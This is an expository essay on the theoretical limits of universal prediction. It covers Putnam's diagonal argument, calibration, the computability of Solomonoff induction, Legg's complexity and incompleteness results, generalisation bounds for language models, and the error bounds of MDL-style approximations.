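Putnam believed that scientists had a method that avoids the problem. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and always predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true rule, scientists eventually adopt it and never abandon it, because each earlier proposal that differs from it sooner or later makes a wrong prediction.

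The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that comparing Putnam's method with Carnap's formula was unfair, because the method gets its hypotheses from outside while the formula had to be complete from the start. If the method includes its supply of hypotheses, then either that supply omits some computable sequence or no program can generate it. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian mixture does just as well as Putnam's method if it receives the right hypotheses. Putnam must then accept either that science cannot discover some computable patterns or that scientists invent hypotheses in a way no program could reproduce.

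The same limit applies to software that rewrites itself. A program that monitors its own errors, searches for new hypotheses and adds them to its list is still one program with a fixed response to every possible data sequence, so the construction still works, because it only needs to run the program.

Carnap replied to Putnam by keeping computability and giving up the demand to learn every computable sequence. He argued that a scientist might reasonably keep rejecting a true hypothesis if, at every stage, someone proposed a simpler one that also fitted the data. This cannot go on forever in a mixture that orders hypotheses by weight, because the weights sum to no more than 1. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,000, for example, at most 1,000 hypotheses can have at least that weight. Carnap's example is therefore a weak reason for giving up the demand. The diagonal argument is a much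 stronger one, because it shows that no computable predictor can meet the demand.

### The statisticians' version

Statisticians met the same problem in the 1980s when they asked how to judge probability forecasts. They tested forecasts for calibration, which requires, for instance, that it rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast chance of rain is 30 per cent. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass this test on the same outcomes must agree in the long run. One could then call the agreed values the objectively correct probabilities for those outcomes.

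No forecaster can pass the test on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, imagined weather that depends on the forecast. If the announced chance of rain is at most one half, the real chance is one half higher; otherwise, it is one minus the announced chance. A forecast of 30 per cent makes the real chance 80 per cent, and a forecast of 80 per cent makes it 20 per cent. Dawid, commenting on Oakes's note, linked it to Putnam's construction. In Dawid's example, which uses that construction, the event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below one half. If the forecaster is computable, another program could therefore forecast the same events without error.

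Laplace's rule shows why a calibration test has to check more than overall averages. On the sequence 010101..., its forecasts approach one half, and half of the bits are 1s, so it appears well calibrated. But its forecasts also approach one half for the even-numbered bits, which are all 1s.

In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Mark Schervish questioned why the data should be computable at all, since nature is not, as far as anyone knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". He also proved that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails even a crude calibration test.

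This objection counts against claiming that a predictor will succeed whatever nature does. It suggests the more modest aim of universal optimality, which requires a predictor only to do about as well as any computable rival on each sequence. The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can achieve this aim either. A universally optimal predictor may fail on a sequence only if every computable rival fails too, but some computable rival predicts $z$ perfectly. The regret of $p$ on $z$ therefore grows without limit, whether or not nature is computable.

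Drawing the announced probability at random can restore calibration, but not learning. *Asymptotic Calibration* describes a game in which nature chooses the data and the forecaster chooses an algorithm, and nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise. Even with randomisation, a program with access to the forecaster's method can calculate the average forecast and choose the bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Random variation around that average can only increase the expected log loss, so the loss is still at least one bit per step. For example, a forecaster who announces 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance loses 1.74 bits per step on average.

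### How semimeasures avoid the argument

Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff and Levin's definition as an attempt to avoid diagonalisation by enlarging the class of hypotheses. Enlarging the class also works for functions on whole numbers, where diagonalisation shows that no program can list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input. If a program could list them as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$, then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be a computable function of this kind, but it would differ from every function on the list.

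If we also allow functions that never return an answer for some inputs, a program can list all the functions by listing all programs. The contradiction also disappears, because if $g$ is number $n$ on the list, calculating $g(n)$ means running a program that never finishes, so $g(n)$ has no value that could differ from $f_n(n)$.

Semimeasures extend probability measures much as partial functions extend total ones. A partial function may be undefined on some inputs, and the probabilities in a semimeasure may sum to less than one. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. This mixture dominates every other member of the class, including every computable measure. Solomonoff's prior $M$, which also dominates the class, meets Putnam's demand for learning and seems to meet a weakened demand for computability.

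Putnam's construction does not work directly on $M$. To choose the next bit, a program would need to know whether the probability $M$ assigns to a 1 is below one half, but it can compute only estimates of unknown accuracy.

### Why the forecasts are harder to compute than the prior

A program can approximate $M(x)$, the probability of a whole sequence, from below, but this does not extend to the forecasts, which are ratios of two such probabilities. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that no program can approach these ratios only from below, or only from above. The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates can converge to them but may rise and fall along the way. The paper also classifies some variants of the prior.

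| Version of the prior | Probability of a whole sequence | Forecast of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's $M$ | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| $M$ rescaled so that its forecasts sum to 1 | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The bottom row holds for some reference machines, and Leike and Hutter construct one. Calculating this version requires knowing which programs print forever, which means confirming infinitely many future bits, each of which may take any amount of time. So the two obvious ways to turn $M$ into a proper probability measure both make it harder to compute.

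After rescaling, the forecasts for 0 and 1 sum to 1, and no program can approach both from below. If one could, then one minus its estimate for 0 would be an upper limit on the forecast for 1. The program could then bound its error and stop at any required precision. That would make the forecasts computable, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that the forecasts of $M$ are not lower semicomputable. Suppose that a program could approach each forecast from below. We could then build a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. To decide where the run ends, we estimate the forecast of another 1 after runs of every length, in parallel. Because the predictor learns the sequence 1111..., one of these forecasts eventually exceeds one half, and we can confirm this when its estimate rises above one half. We put a 0 at that point, then add 1s until the forecast of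 another 1 again exceeds one half, put in another 0, and so on.

The resulting sequence is computable. Before each 0, the predictor gave 1 a probability above one half, so its log loss on that 0 is more than one bit. The sequence contains infinitely many 0s, so the predictor's total loss is infinite. Solomonoff's predictor has finite total loss on any computable sequence, so the supposition must be false. Against Laplace's rule, the same procedure produces 101010...

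This is essentially Putnam's own proof from 1963. His computability condition required only that, after any data, a program could find some number of further 1s that would push the forecast of another 1 above one half. The program did not have to calculate the forecasts themselves. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that Solomonoff and Levin's approach does not overcome the argument.

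### Issuing a forecast now

Suppose a forecaster sees a string $x$ and searches for programs that print it. After an hour, the forecaster has found two 40-bit programs. One continues with a 0 and the other with a 1, so the estimated probability of a 1 is one half. After a year, a slow 30-bit program finishes printing $x$ and continues with a 0, and the estimate falls to about 0.001. A century later, a very slow 20-bit program finishes printing $x$ and continues with a 1, and the estimate rises to about 0.999. Each revision follows from the formula, and no general method can determine whether another will come.

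Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, because it allows an anytime algorithm, one that can stop at any moment and give a preliminary answer. Ideals beyond this level would need a machine that can solve the halting problem by deciding, for every program, whether it ever finishes.

Sterkenburg argues that this is not enough for a prediction method. A forecaster must stop the calculation at some point, because waiting for the exact value would mean never issuing a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the calculation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the forecaster has no method that anyone can carry out.

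Suppose a forecaster allows $2^n$ steps for its $n$th forecast. A program for the defeating sequence must compute that forecast before it can print the $n$th bit. The program may be short, and so have a large weight in Solomonoff's prior, but it always takes more steps than the forecaster allows. If the limit is raised, the forecaster can learn this sequence, but there is a slower one that it cannot learn.

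Accepting all limit-computable predictors and looking for the best of them also fails. A machine with the answers to the halting problem could calculate the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor and choose the less likely bit each time. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, so another limit-computable predictor predicts every bit correctly. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies at each higher level of computability. Solomonoff's predictor can be guaranteed to learn all computable sequences only because it is not computable itself.

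### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff's approach cannot give both of their standard replies to two familiar objections at once. The first objection is that the forecasts depend on an arbitrary reference machine, and defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge to each other as data accumulate. They answer the second objection, that nobody can calculate the forecasts, by pointing out that computable approximations exist.

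The convergence reply relies on dominance. By the invariance theorem, the predictors for any two machines dominate each other, so neither gives probability zero to anything that the other considers possible. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then shows that their largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both give probability zero. (The theorem requires proper probability measures, so Neth applies it to rescaled versions of the prior.)

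Computable approximations need not have this property. Putnam's construction shows that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. If the reference machine acts like a fair coin unless its input starts with 200 zeros, an approximation that skips those inputs will forecast one half forever. In a simplified case, an approximation on an ordinary machine gives half its weight to "always 0" and half to a fair coin. After ten 0s, it gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to all later bits being 0, and this rises with each further 0, while the first approximation always gives that outcome probability zero.

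Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one forecaster thinks something is possible and another gives it probability zero, the first must give a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. In the example, the forecaster who thinks "always 0" is possible initially gives such disagreement a probability of one half.

An approximation could avoid skipping those inputs forever by examining longer programs and allowing more time as data arrive, but if a program sets that schedule, the whole procedure is still a computable predictor, and there is a sequence on which it fails. A second predictor on the same machine, with a much faster-growing time limit, could run the program for that sequence and learn it. The two predictors would then disagree forever on that sequence. So even if people agreed on a reference machine,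 they would still have to choose an approximation method.

Neth considers accepting only approximations that agree about what is possible. This would restore convergence, but the approximations would then all assign probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. Agreement would depend on an assumption about the data beyond computability, the kind of assumption Solomonoff's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

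A referee suggested a different defence to Neth, in which the forecaster adopts Solomonoff's prior as a statement of belief and uses the approximation only as a calculating tool, like a pocket calculator that rounds its answers. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior that it can neither represent nor act on. Even if it can, the defence does not protect the forecasts. The error in an approximation to Solomonoff's forecasts is unknown, unlike a pocket calculator's rounding error. The forecaster's losses depend on the probabilities it announces, and if a program produces those, the diagonal argument applies to them whatever the forecaster believes.

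Subjective Bayesians can accept Neth's conclusion because they regard a prior as expressing personal assumptions and do not expect everyone to agree eventually. Neth argues against the stronger claim that Solomonoff's prior is objective or universal. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an ideal may be worth approximating even if nobody can reach it.

Despite this dilemma, approximations can often agree in practice. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true source, their predictions converge to each other with probability 1. Two forecasters can therefore expect to agree eventually if they can show that the source belongs to a class that both predictors cover, but no computable predictor covers every computable source.

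## Must a powerful predictor be too complex to analyse?

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program with this ability must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it has to learn. He also proved that, above a certain level of complexity, no mathematical proof can show that a particular program has the ability. Both results depend on sequences that take far too long to compute in practice, and they do not rule out proofs of many other guarantees.

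### What counts as learning

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always stops, and outputs a single guess for the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if every guess is right from some point on:

$$\text{there is an } m \text{ such that } p(x_1\dots x_n)=x_{n+1}\text{ for all } n\ge m.$$

This definition is lenient. The predictor may make any number of errors before step $m$, nobody has to know what $m$ is, and the program may use unlimited time and memory. If Solomonoff's predictor always guesses the likelier bit, it makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence and so meets the standard. But it is not a program, and Legg asks what programs can do. For simplicity, Legg considers only programs that make definite guesses, but those that output probabilities run into the same difficulty.

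The complexity of a predictor, $K(p)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, so writing the predictor in a needlessly long way does not increase it. Legg writes $C_n$ for the set of all sequences with complexity at most $n$ bits, and asks how complex a predictor must be to learn to predict every sequence in $C_n$.

### Simple predictors can learn complex sequences

A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, even if the sequence starts with a million random bits. This is somewhat weak evidence that a simple predictor is enough, since the program gets about half of the random bits wrong and predicts reliably only once the run of 0s begins.

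Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), gives a better example, a block of a million random bits repeated forever. However much of the beginning is removed, the rest still takes about a million bits to describe. Yet a short program can learn to predict the sequence. The program looks for a pattern made of $a$ initial bits followed by a repeating block of $b$ bits. It tries the pairs $(a,b)$ in order of their sum and predicts by continuing the first pattern that fits the data. Soon after the second copy of the block begins, the shorter patterns have all failed and every prediction is right. The same program learns any sequence that eventually repeats, however complex, because it can copy the repeating block from the data.

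### Why a general predictor must be complex

The difficulty arises when the predictor has to learn every sequence in $C_n$. For any predictor $p$, the diagonal argument gives a sequence in which each term is the opposite of $p$'s guess. This sequence has complexity at most $K(p)+c$, where the constant $c$ covers the extra instructions for reversing the guesses.

If $p$ learns everything in $C_n$, this sequence cannot belong to $C_n$, so its complexity is greater than $n$. It follows that

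$$K(p)>n-c.$$

If the extra instructions take 50 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 950 bits. The program that looks for repeating blocks can learn some sequences much more complex than itself, but it fails on at least one that is only slightly more complex.

Legg shows that this lower limit is nearly exact by constructing a predictor for $C_n$ with complexity $n+O(\log n)$. The predictor uses the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. To guess bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then chooses one of these whose first $k$ output bits match the data and predicts that program's next output bit.

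The wait always ends, because at least $h$ programs get that far. For small $k$, the first $h$ to arrive may include programs that later stop printing. Once $k$ is large enough, none of those programs get that far, and the predictor waits for exactly the $h$ programs that print forever. These generate finitely many different sequences, which can be distinguished with enough data. For $n=1{,}000$, writing down $h$ takes at most about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

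The construction proves that the predictor exists but does not provide a way to find it. No program can compute $h$ for every $n$, because that would settle which programs print forever. One could in principle write a candidate predictor for each possible value of $h$, and one of them would be correct. A candidate whose value is too high eventually gets stuck waiting for programs that never arrive, while one whose value is too low may leave out the slowest programs.

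Legg concludes that no computable theory of prediction is both elegant and highly general. Solomonoff's theory is elegant but not computable. A highly complex theory would be very hard to analyse, so Legg expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

The lower limit on complexity only weakly supports this last step. A thousand bits is 125 characters, about the length of a sentence, and mathematicians regularly reason about much longer definitions. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Nearly all the complexity of Legg's predictor for $C_n$ lies in the number $h$, and the rest of its design takes one paragraph to explain. Legg's incompleteness theorem is a stronger argument, because it does not depend on how hard people find long programs.

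### The incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, such as standard set theory, for which a program can check whether a proof is valid. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true statements have no proof in any given consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic. Gregory Chaitin later proved this using program length, and Legg adapts that proof to predictors.

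Legg proves that every formal system $F$ that can express the relevant statements has a threshold $m$. For every $n > m$, $F$ cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence in $C_n$, although infinitely many programs do.

The proof uses a hypothetical search program that goes through all the proofs in $F$ one by one. If it finds a proof that some program $p$ learns everything in $C_n$, it prints $p$ and stops. The search program has to contain a description of $F$, the code for listing proofs and the number $n$. Only the last depends on $n$, and it takes very little space. In Legg's coding, the number 10,000 takes about 22 bits.

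Suppose that the fixed parts take 5,000 bits and that $n$ is 10,000, so the search program is about 5,022 bits long. If it ever found a proof and printed $p$, it would itself be a short description of $p$, and the complexity of $p$ would be at most about 5,022 bits. But a predictor that learns everything in $C_{10{,}000}$ must have a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The search therefore never succeeds, which means that $F$ contains no such proof. Raising $n$ to a million adds about 8 bits to the search program and 990,000 bits to the complexity that the predictor must have, so the contradiction only gets worse. (The 2006 paper prints the inequality for the complexity of $p$ the wrong way round at this step, and Legg's thesis corrects it.)

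This argument assumes that everything $F$ proves about predictors is true. If $F$ can also carry out the diagonal argument, as the usual axioms of mathematics can, then $F$ only needs to be consistent.

Legg estimates that the threshold $m$ is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but gives no calculation. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the threshold is the length of a page of text. Legg also extends the results to agents that learn from rewards, since such an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

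Ordinary mathematics can prove that one of the candidates with different values of $h$ learns everything in $C_n$, and that each candidate succeeds if its value of $h$ is correct. But it cannot prove which value is correct. Adding the right value as a new axiom would make it possible to prove that the matching predictor works. That axiom would contain roughly $n$ bits of information, so the axioms have to supply about as much information as the predictor needs.

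### Sequences that only complex predictors can learn

The lower limit on $K(p)$ applies to a predictor that must learn a whole class of sequences. Some sequences in the class have a simple predictor of their own, as the repeating block of random bits does, but others do not. Legg proves that for every $n$, there is a sequence with a complexity of about $n$ that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn.

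The proof combines all the predictors shorter than $n$ bits into one, which always follows whichever of them has made the fewest errors so far. Each term of the hard sequence is the opposite of the combined predictor's guess, so the predictor being followed makes an error at every step. If a short predictor ever stopped making errors, it would eventually have the fewest. The combined predictor would then follow it, and it would make another error. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many errors. Building the combined predictor requires knowing how many programs shorter than $n$ bits are valid predictors, which is another number that nobody can calculate in general. This number accounts for most of the sequence's complexity.

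Legg then proves that such sequences are extremely slow to compute. If some program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all $n$ beyond some point, then a single short predictor learns the sequence, however complex the sequence is. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. From the programs that have printed the observed bits and at least one more, it picks the shortest, breaking ties in a fixed order, and guesses the next bit that program printed. Only finitely many programs rank ahead of the one that generates the sequence, and any that would give wrong guesses eventually contradict the data and are ruled out, so after some point every guess is right.

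So if a sequence has no simple predictor, every program that prints it must take at least $2^n$ steps to reach bit $n$, for infinitely many values of $n$. At bit 200, that would be about $10^{60}$ steps. A computer that had performed $10^{18}$ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$. Legg notes in the thesis that any growing computable function could replace $2^n$, which would make the short predictor slower but hardly any longer.

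Such sequences hardly matter in practice, because no computer could print the slow stretches that make them hard. Those stretches might begin only after a trillion bits, so no finite data set can rule out that its source is one of these sequences.

This changes the answer to the question in Legg's title. Any computer that prints bits at a steady rate stays within the limit of $2^n$ steps in the long run, so the short predictor learns every sequence that such a computer could produce. The predictor is computable and can be described in a few lines, so an elegant universal predictor exists for all the sequences that anyone could generate in practice.

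However, the predictor is too slow to be useful. To make one guess after 50 bits, it runs about $2^{51}$ programs for $2^{51}$ steps each, which would take about 160,000 years at $10^{18}$ steps per second. For realistic sources, the obstacle is therefore computing time, and the predictor does not need to be complex.

Legg observes that the lower limit also holds for measures of complexity that include time or memory, because reversing a guess takes very little of either. This version of the limit does matter in practice. If a predictor takes one second per guess, a similar computer can run it and print the opposite of each guess, at nearly one bit per second, so that every guess is wrong. A predictor that can learn everything a computer might print at that speed must take longer per guess.

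Cryptography provides less contrived examples. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short secret string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that cryptographers believe some generators are secure, meaning that no predictor running in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing. Legg's short predictor would eventually learn to predict the output by finding the seed, but trying every 128-bit seed would take about $3\times10^{38}$ attempts. A predictor with the right seed built in would get every bit right immediately, and its program would be only 128 bits longer. So a predictor with limited time may need built-in information that it could in principle have worked out from the data.

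In the 2006 paper, Legg finds that limiting only the sources' computing time makes the problem trivial, because the short predictor then solves it. Limiting their memory has the same effect, since it also bounds their computing time. The remaining option is to limit both the sources and the predictors, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually does. Legg warns that this is much harder to analyse.

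### What mathematics can still prove

The incompleteness theorem concerns one kind of statement, that a particular program learns every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that are impossibly slow to compute. Legg sums up the theorem as saying that beyond a certain complexity, it is impossible to find any of these powerful algorithms using mathematics. That summary is too strong if it means that mathematics can establish little about powerful predictors.

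Legg's own proofs contain two counterexamples to the broader claim. The program that looks for repeating blocks provably learns every sequence that eventually repeats. The short predictor provably learns every sequence that some program can print within the time limit. Both are explicit programs, and their guarantees cover arbitrarily complex sequences. The incompleteness theorem does not apply because neither guarantee covers all of $C_n$.

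The theorem does not block regret bounds either. They follow from dominance alone, however complicated the hypotheses in the mixture are.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents both kinds of result. The first half gives guarantees for Bayesian learners whose countable list of hypotheses includes the true source. A mixture predictor's total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance, is again at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the true source's prior weight. For a learner that predicts with the single most probable hypothesis, the limit is $21/w$. If $w$ is 1/1,000, these limits are about 7 and 21,000.

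According to the paper, Bayesian learning can fail badly if the true source is missing from the list, which is a reason to make the list as long as possible. The second half of the paper examines the longest possible list, which includes every computable source, and repeats Legg's lower limit and incompleteness theorem. The paper concludes that there is "no hope for a general learning algorithm" that people can implement and that learns any computable data.

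That verdict is correct as worded, because the diagonal argument alone rules out learning all computable data. But the paper omits Legg's result on computing time, so a reader could easily think the verdict also covers the data people encounter in practice. The guarantees in the paper's first half show how much one can prove without full generality.

### Complexity that nobody writes down

Legg's lower limit applies to the finished predictor, which nobody has to write by hand. A short training program can use a large body of text to adjust a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts. The trained network can then contain a lot of information from the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a measured capacity of 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 300 parameters could hold 1,000 bits, and a model with a billion parameters could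 hold more than 3 billion.

So people can still build powerful predictors, even though such predictors must be complex. They can design a simple learning procedure and let the data supply the rest of the complexity. Legg's argument against an elegant theory applies to the trained predictor, so there could still be an elegant theory of how to train it.

However, training does not get around the theorem itself. A predictor for $C_n$ needs about $n$ bits, but a program can have that many bits without being a predictor for $C_n$. For example, storing a billion coin tosses makes a program extremely complex but does not improve its predictions. The predictor needs specific information, such as the value of $h$, and Legg points out that it cannot obtain this just by observing the sequence. There is no reason to expect ordinary text to contain this information.

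Training can also produce a large, capable network with low Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, using no human games. The rules and the training algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. If AlphaZero's random choices came from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed, a short program could reproduce the network exactly by repeating the training. The network's Kolmogorov complexity would then be low, although its strategies might be very hard to understand.

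By Legg's theorem, no predictor produced in this way could learn every sequence of moderate complexity. AlphaZero's success shows that a system can be extremely good at a difficult task without that ability. Legg's theorem therefore does not prove that AI systems must become harder to understand as they become more capable. They may well do so, but Kolmogorov complexity does not measure practical ability or how hard a system is to understand.

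Researchers can also prove guarantees for individual networks far above Legg's threshold. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, if both come from the same source. The bound is tight when the model's description is short relative to the amount of training data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtained informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Earlier informative bounds had covered only compressed versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and these versions wrote ungrammatical text.

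*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions. At each training step, a "student" model generates many samples of text, and a stronger "teacher" model selects one for the student to train on. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the list of selections can repeat the training and recover the final student, so the list serves as a description of it. Where the two models' predictions are already similar, a selection takes almost no space to record. For language models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of a given computing budget, the description is about one bit per parameter.

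For a model with a billion parameters, that is about a billion bits, a million times Legg's estimate of the threshold. Qiu and colleagues still obtain a generalisation guarantee for models of this size, and it tightens as the models and their data sets grow. The guarantee covers average performance on text like the training text and holds with high probability over the choice of training data. It does not cover unfamiliar kinds of sequence, so it does not conflict with Legg's theorem.

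Legg's position had softened by the time of the thesis, five months after the paper with Poland and Zeugmann. Legg still rules out a predictor for all sequences of moderate complexity, but adds that many of the theoretical problems "go away" once the sources have even weak limits on their computing time. The thesis therefore recommends aiming for efficient prediction of sequences that a program can generate with limited resources. Legg does not know how best to define that class, but thinks somebody might first discover an elegant algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequence efficiently, and then define the class as the sequences that algorithm predicts easily.

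## How much of the guarantee survives approximation?

An approximation to the mixture can be almost as good as the mixture on average and still be thousands of times worse on a particular source. The risk is greatest for sources with low prior weight. The exact mixture's total error is at most about the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the source's weight. For the approximations that mathematicians have analysed, the bound is usually closer to 1/w itself, and some approximations have no bound.

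### Predicting with the best single hypothesis

A mixture predictor has to update every hypothesis at every step. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* points out that people often cannot compute the mixture, and that even a good approximation is expensive. The minimum description length (MDL) principle offers a cheaper method, which is to predict with one hypothesis at a time. Naming a hypothesis $\nu$ of weight $w_\nu$ takes $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ bits, and encoding the data $x$ with its help takes another $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$ bits. The MDL predictor picks the hypothesis with the smallest total,

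$$L(\nu;x)=\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)},$$

which is also the hypothesis with the highest weight after updating by Bayes's rule. It forecasts the next symbol as if that hypothesis were true, then chooses again when the symbol arrives.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that much of machine learning works roughly like this. Someone who trains a neural network with a penalty for complexity, and then predicts with that one network, is searching for an MDL hypothesis. The paper also proves the limit given earlier of $21/w$ on the total squared error of a learner that uses only the most probable hypothesis. The mixture's limit is $\ln(1/w)$. Both limits add the squared errors for 0 and for 1. For a source with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the limit is about 22 million for the single hypothesis and about 14 for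 the mixture.

An example adapted from the paper shows the gap between the two methods. Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights. The true one predicts 1s forever. Each of the others predicts 1s until it switches permanently to 0s, and each switches at a different one of the first 999 steps. At each of those steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis therefore predicts a 0. One version of MDL compares the best hypothesis for each possible next bit. Because the weights are equal, it gives each bit a probability of one half at all 999 steps, for a total squared error of about 500. The mixture counts all the surviving hypotheses that predict each bit, so it gives a 0 a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the first step, and its total squared error is less than 1.3.

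MDL does badly here because it relies entirely on one hypothesis, even when that hypothesis is tied with others or barely ahead of them. When the data refute it, another false hypothesis can take its place. Up to $1/w$ hypotheses can have a weight of at least $w$, and MDL may use each of them in turn.

Poland and Hutter show that the $1/w$ limit is sharp, up to a constant factor, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. They consider this case tolerable in practice because the error at step $n$ shrinks like $1/n$, so the total becomes large only after an enormous number of steps. In the example with the switches, by contrast, the error stays large throughout the first $1/w$ steps. For independent observations, other researchers had already proved that the error falls rapidly if the prior weights decrease quickly enough. Poland and Hutter leave open which conditions would ensure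 a rapid fall for other kinds of source.

### Predicting with the shortest program

A more drastic simplification keeps only the shortest program that prints the data. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies this method, which replaces Solomonoff's sum $M(x)$ with its largest term,

$$m(x)=2^{-\text{length of the shortest program that prints } x}.$$

On a computable sequence, predicting with the shortest program that prints the data so far eventually gives only correct predictions. That program is never longer than the shortest one that prints the whole sequence. Only finitely many programs are that short, and every wrong one among them eventually fails to match the data.

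On random data, forecasts based on $m(x)$ can stay wrong forever. Program lengths are whole numbers, so $m(x)$ is always a power of one half. Once the two forecasts are rescaled to sum to 1, they can only be 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5, 4/5 and so on. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the nearest of these is 2/3. The forecast is wrong by at least 1/15 (about 0.067) at every step, so the total squared error is infinite.

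Even on simple sequences, convergence can be too slow to be useful. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints 0s forever, while almost every other 64-bit program prints some number of 0s and then 1s. This is a much larger version of the example with the switches. On the sequence 000..., the shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 have the same length for $2^{64}-2$ steps, and Hutter counts that many prediction errors. Solomonoff's predictor on the same machine combines the predictions of all the programs, and the probabilities it assigns to a 1 add up to only about 44 over the same period.

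These failures are surprising because $m$ and $M$ differ by at most a constant factor on typical sequences from a computable source, and $m$ dominates every computable source. Hutter shows that these properties do not guarantee good prediction, contrary to what a standard textbook had concluded. Dominance implies small errors only if the forecast probabilities for 0 and 1 never sum to more than 1. Forecasts based on $m$ often exceed that limit, and rescaling them can destroy the dominance. An approximation can therefore assign nearly correct probabilities to whole sequences and still predict badly.

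MDL in its two-part form avoids the trouble with the 60 per cent coin, because the coin itself can be one of the hypotheses.

### Nearly the best hypothesis

Finding the best hypothesis is often impractical, and for Solomonoff's class no program can always do it. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask what happens when the search only gets close. They score each hypothesis by

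$$\lambda\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for complexity. Ordinary MDL has $\lambda=1$.

Suppose first that the search always returns a hypothesis within $C$ bits of the best score, where $C$ stays the same however long the sequence grows. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, the total squared error is finite and is at most

$$336\,\lambda\,2^{C/\lambda}\,\frac{1}{w}.$$

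A false hypothesis can stay within the slack of $C$ bits for a while, but the evidence against it usually grows until the hypothesis falls further behind than that. With $\lambda=1$, every extra bit of slack doubles the limit, so a slack of 10 bits multiplies it by 1,024. With a stronger penalty of $\lambda=7$, the same slack multiplies it by only about 19. The paper also proves that no analysis could improve this dependence on $\lambda$, $C$ and $w$ by much in the worst case.

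If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the error can be infinite. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The fair-coin hypothesis takes only a few bits to describe but needs 1,000 bits to encode the tosses. Another hypothesis stores all the tosses in its own description, which takes slightly more than 1,000 bits, and needs no further bits to encode them. Because the score counts only nine tenths of the description's length, this hypothesis scores a little over 900, below the fair coin's score, and is chosen. It predicts the next toss with certainty and is wrong half the time. After that toss, a hypothesis that stores all 1,001 tosses can replace it. With $\lambda=1$, the fair coin is eventually chosen, because a description that stores the tosses must also mark where they end, and the number of bits needed for this grows beyond any fixed slack.

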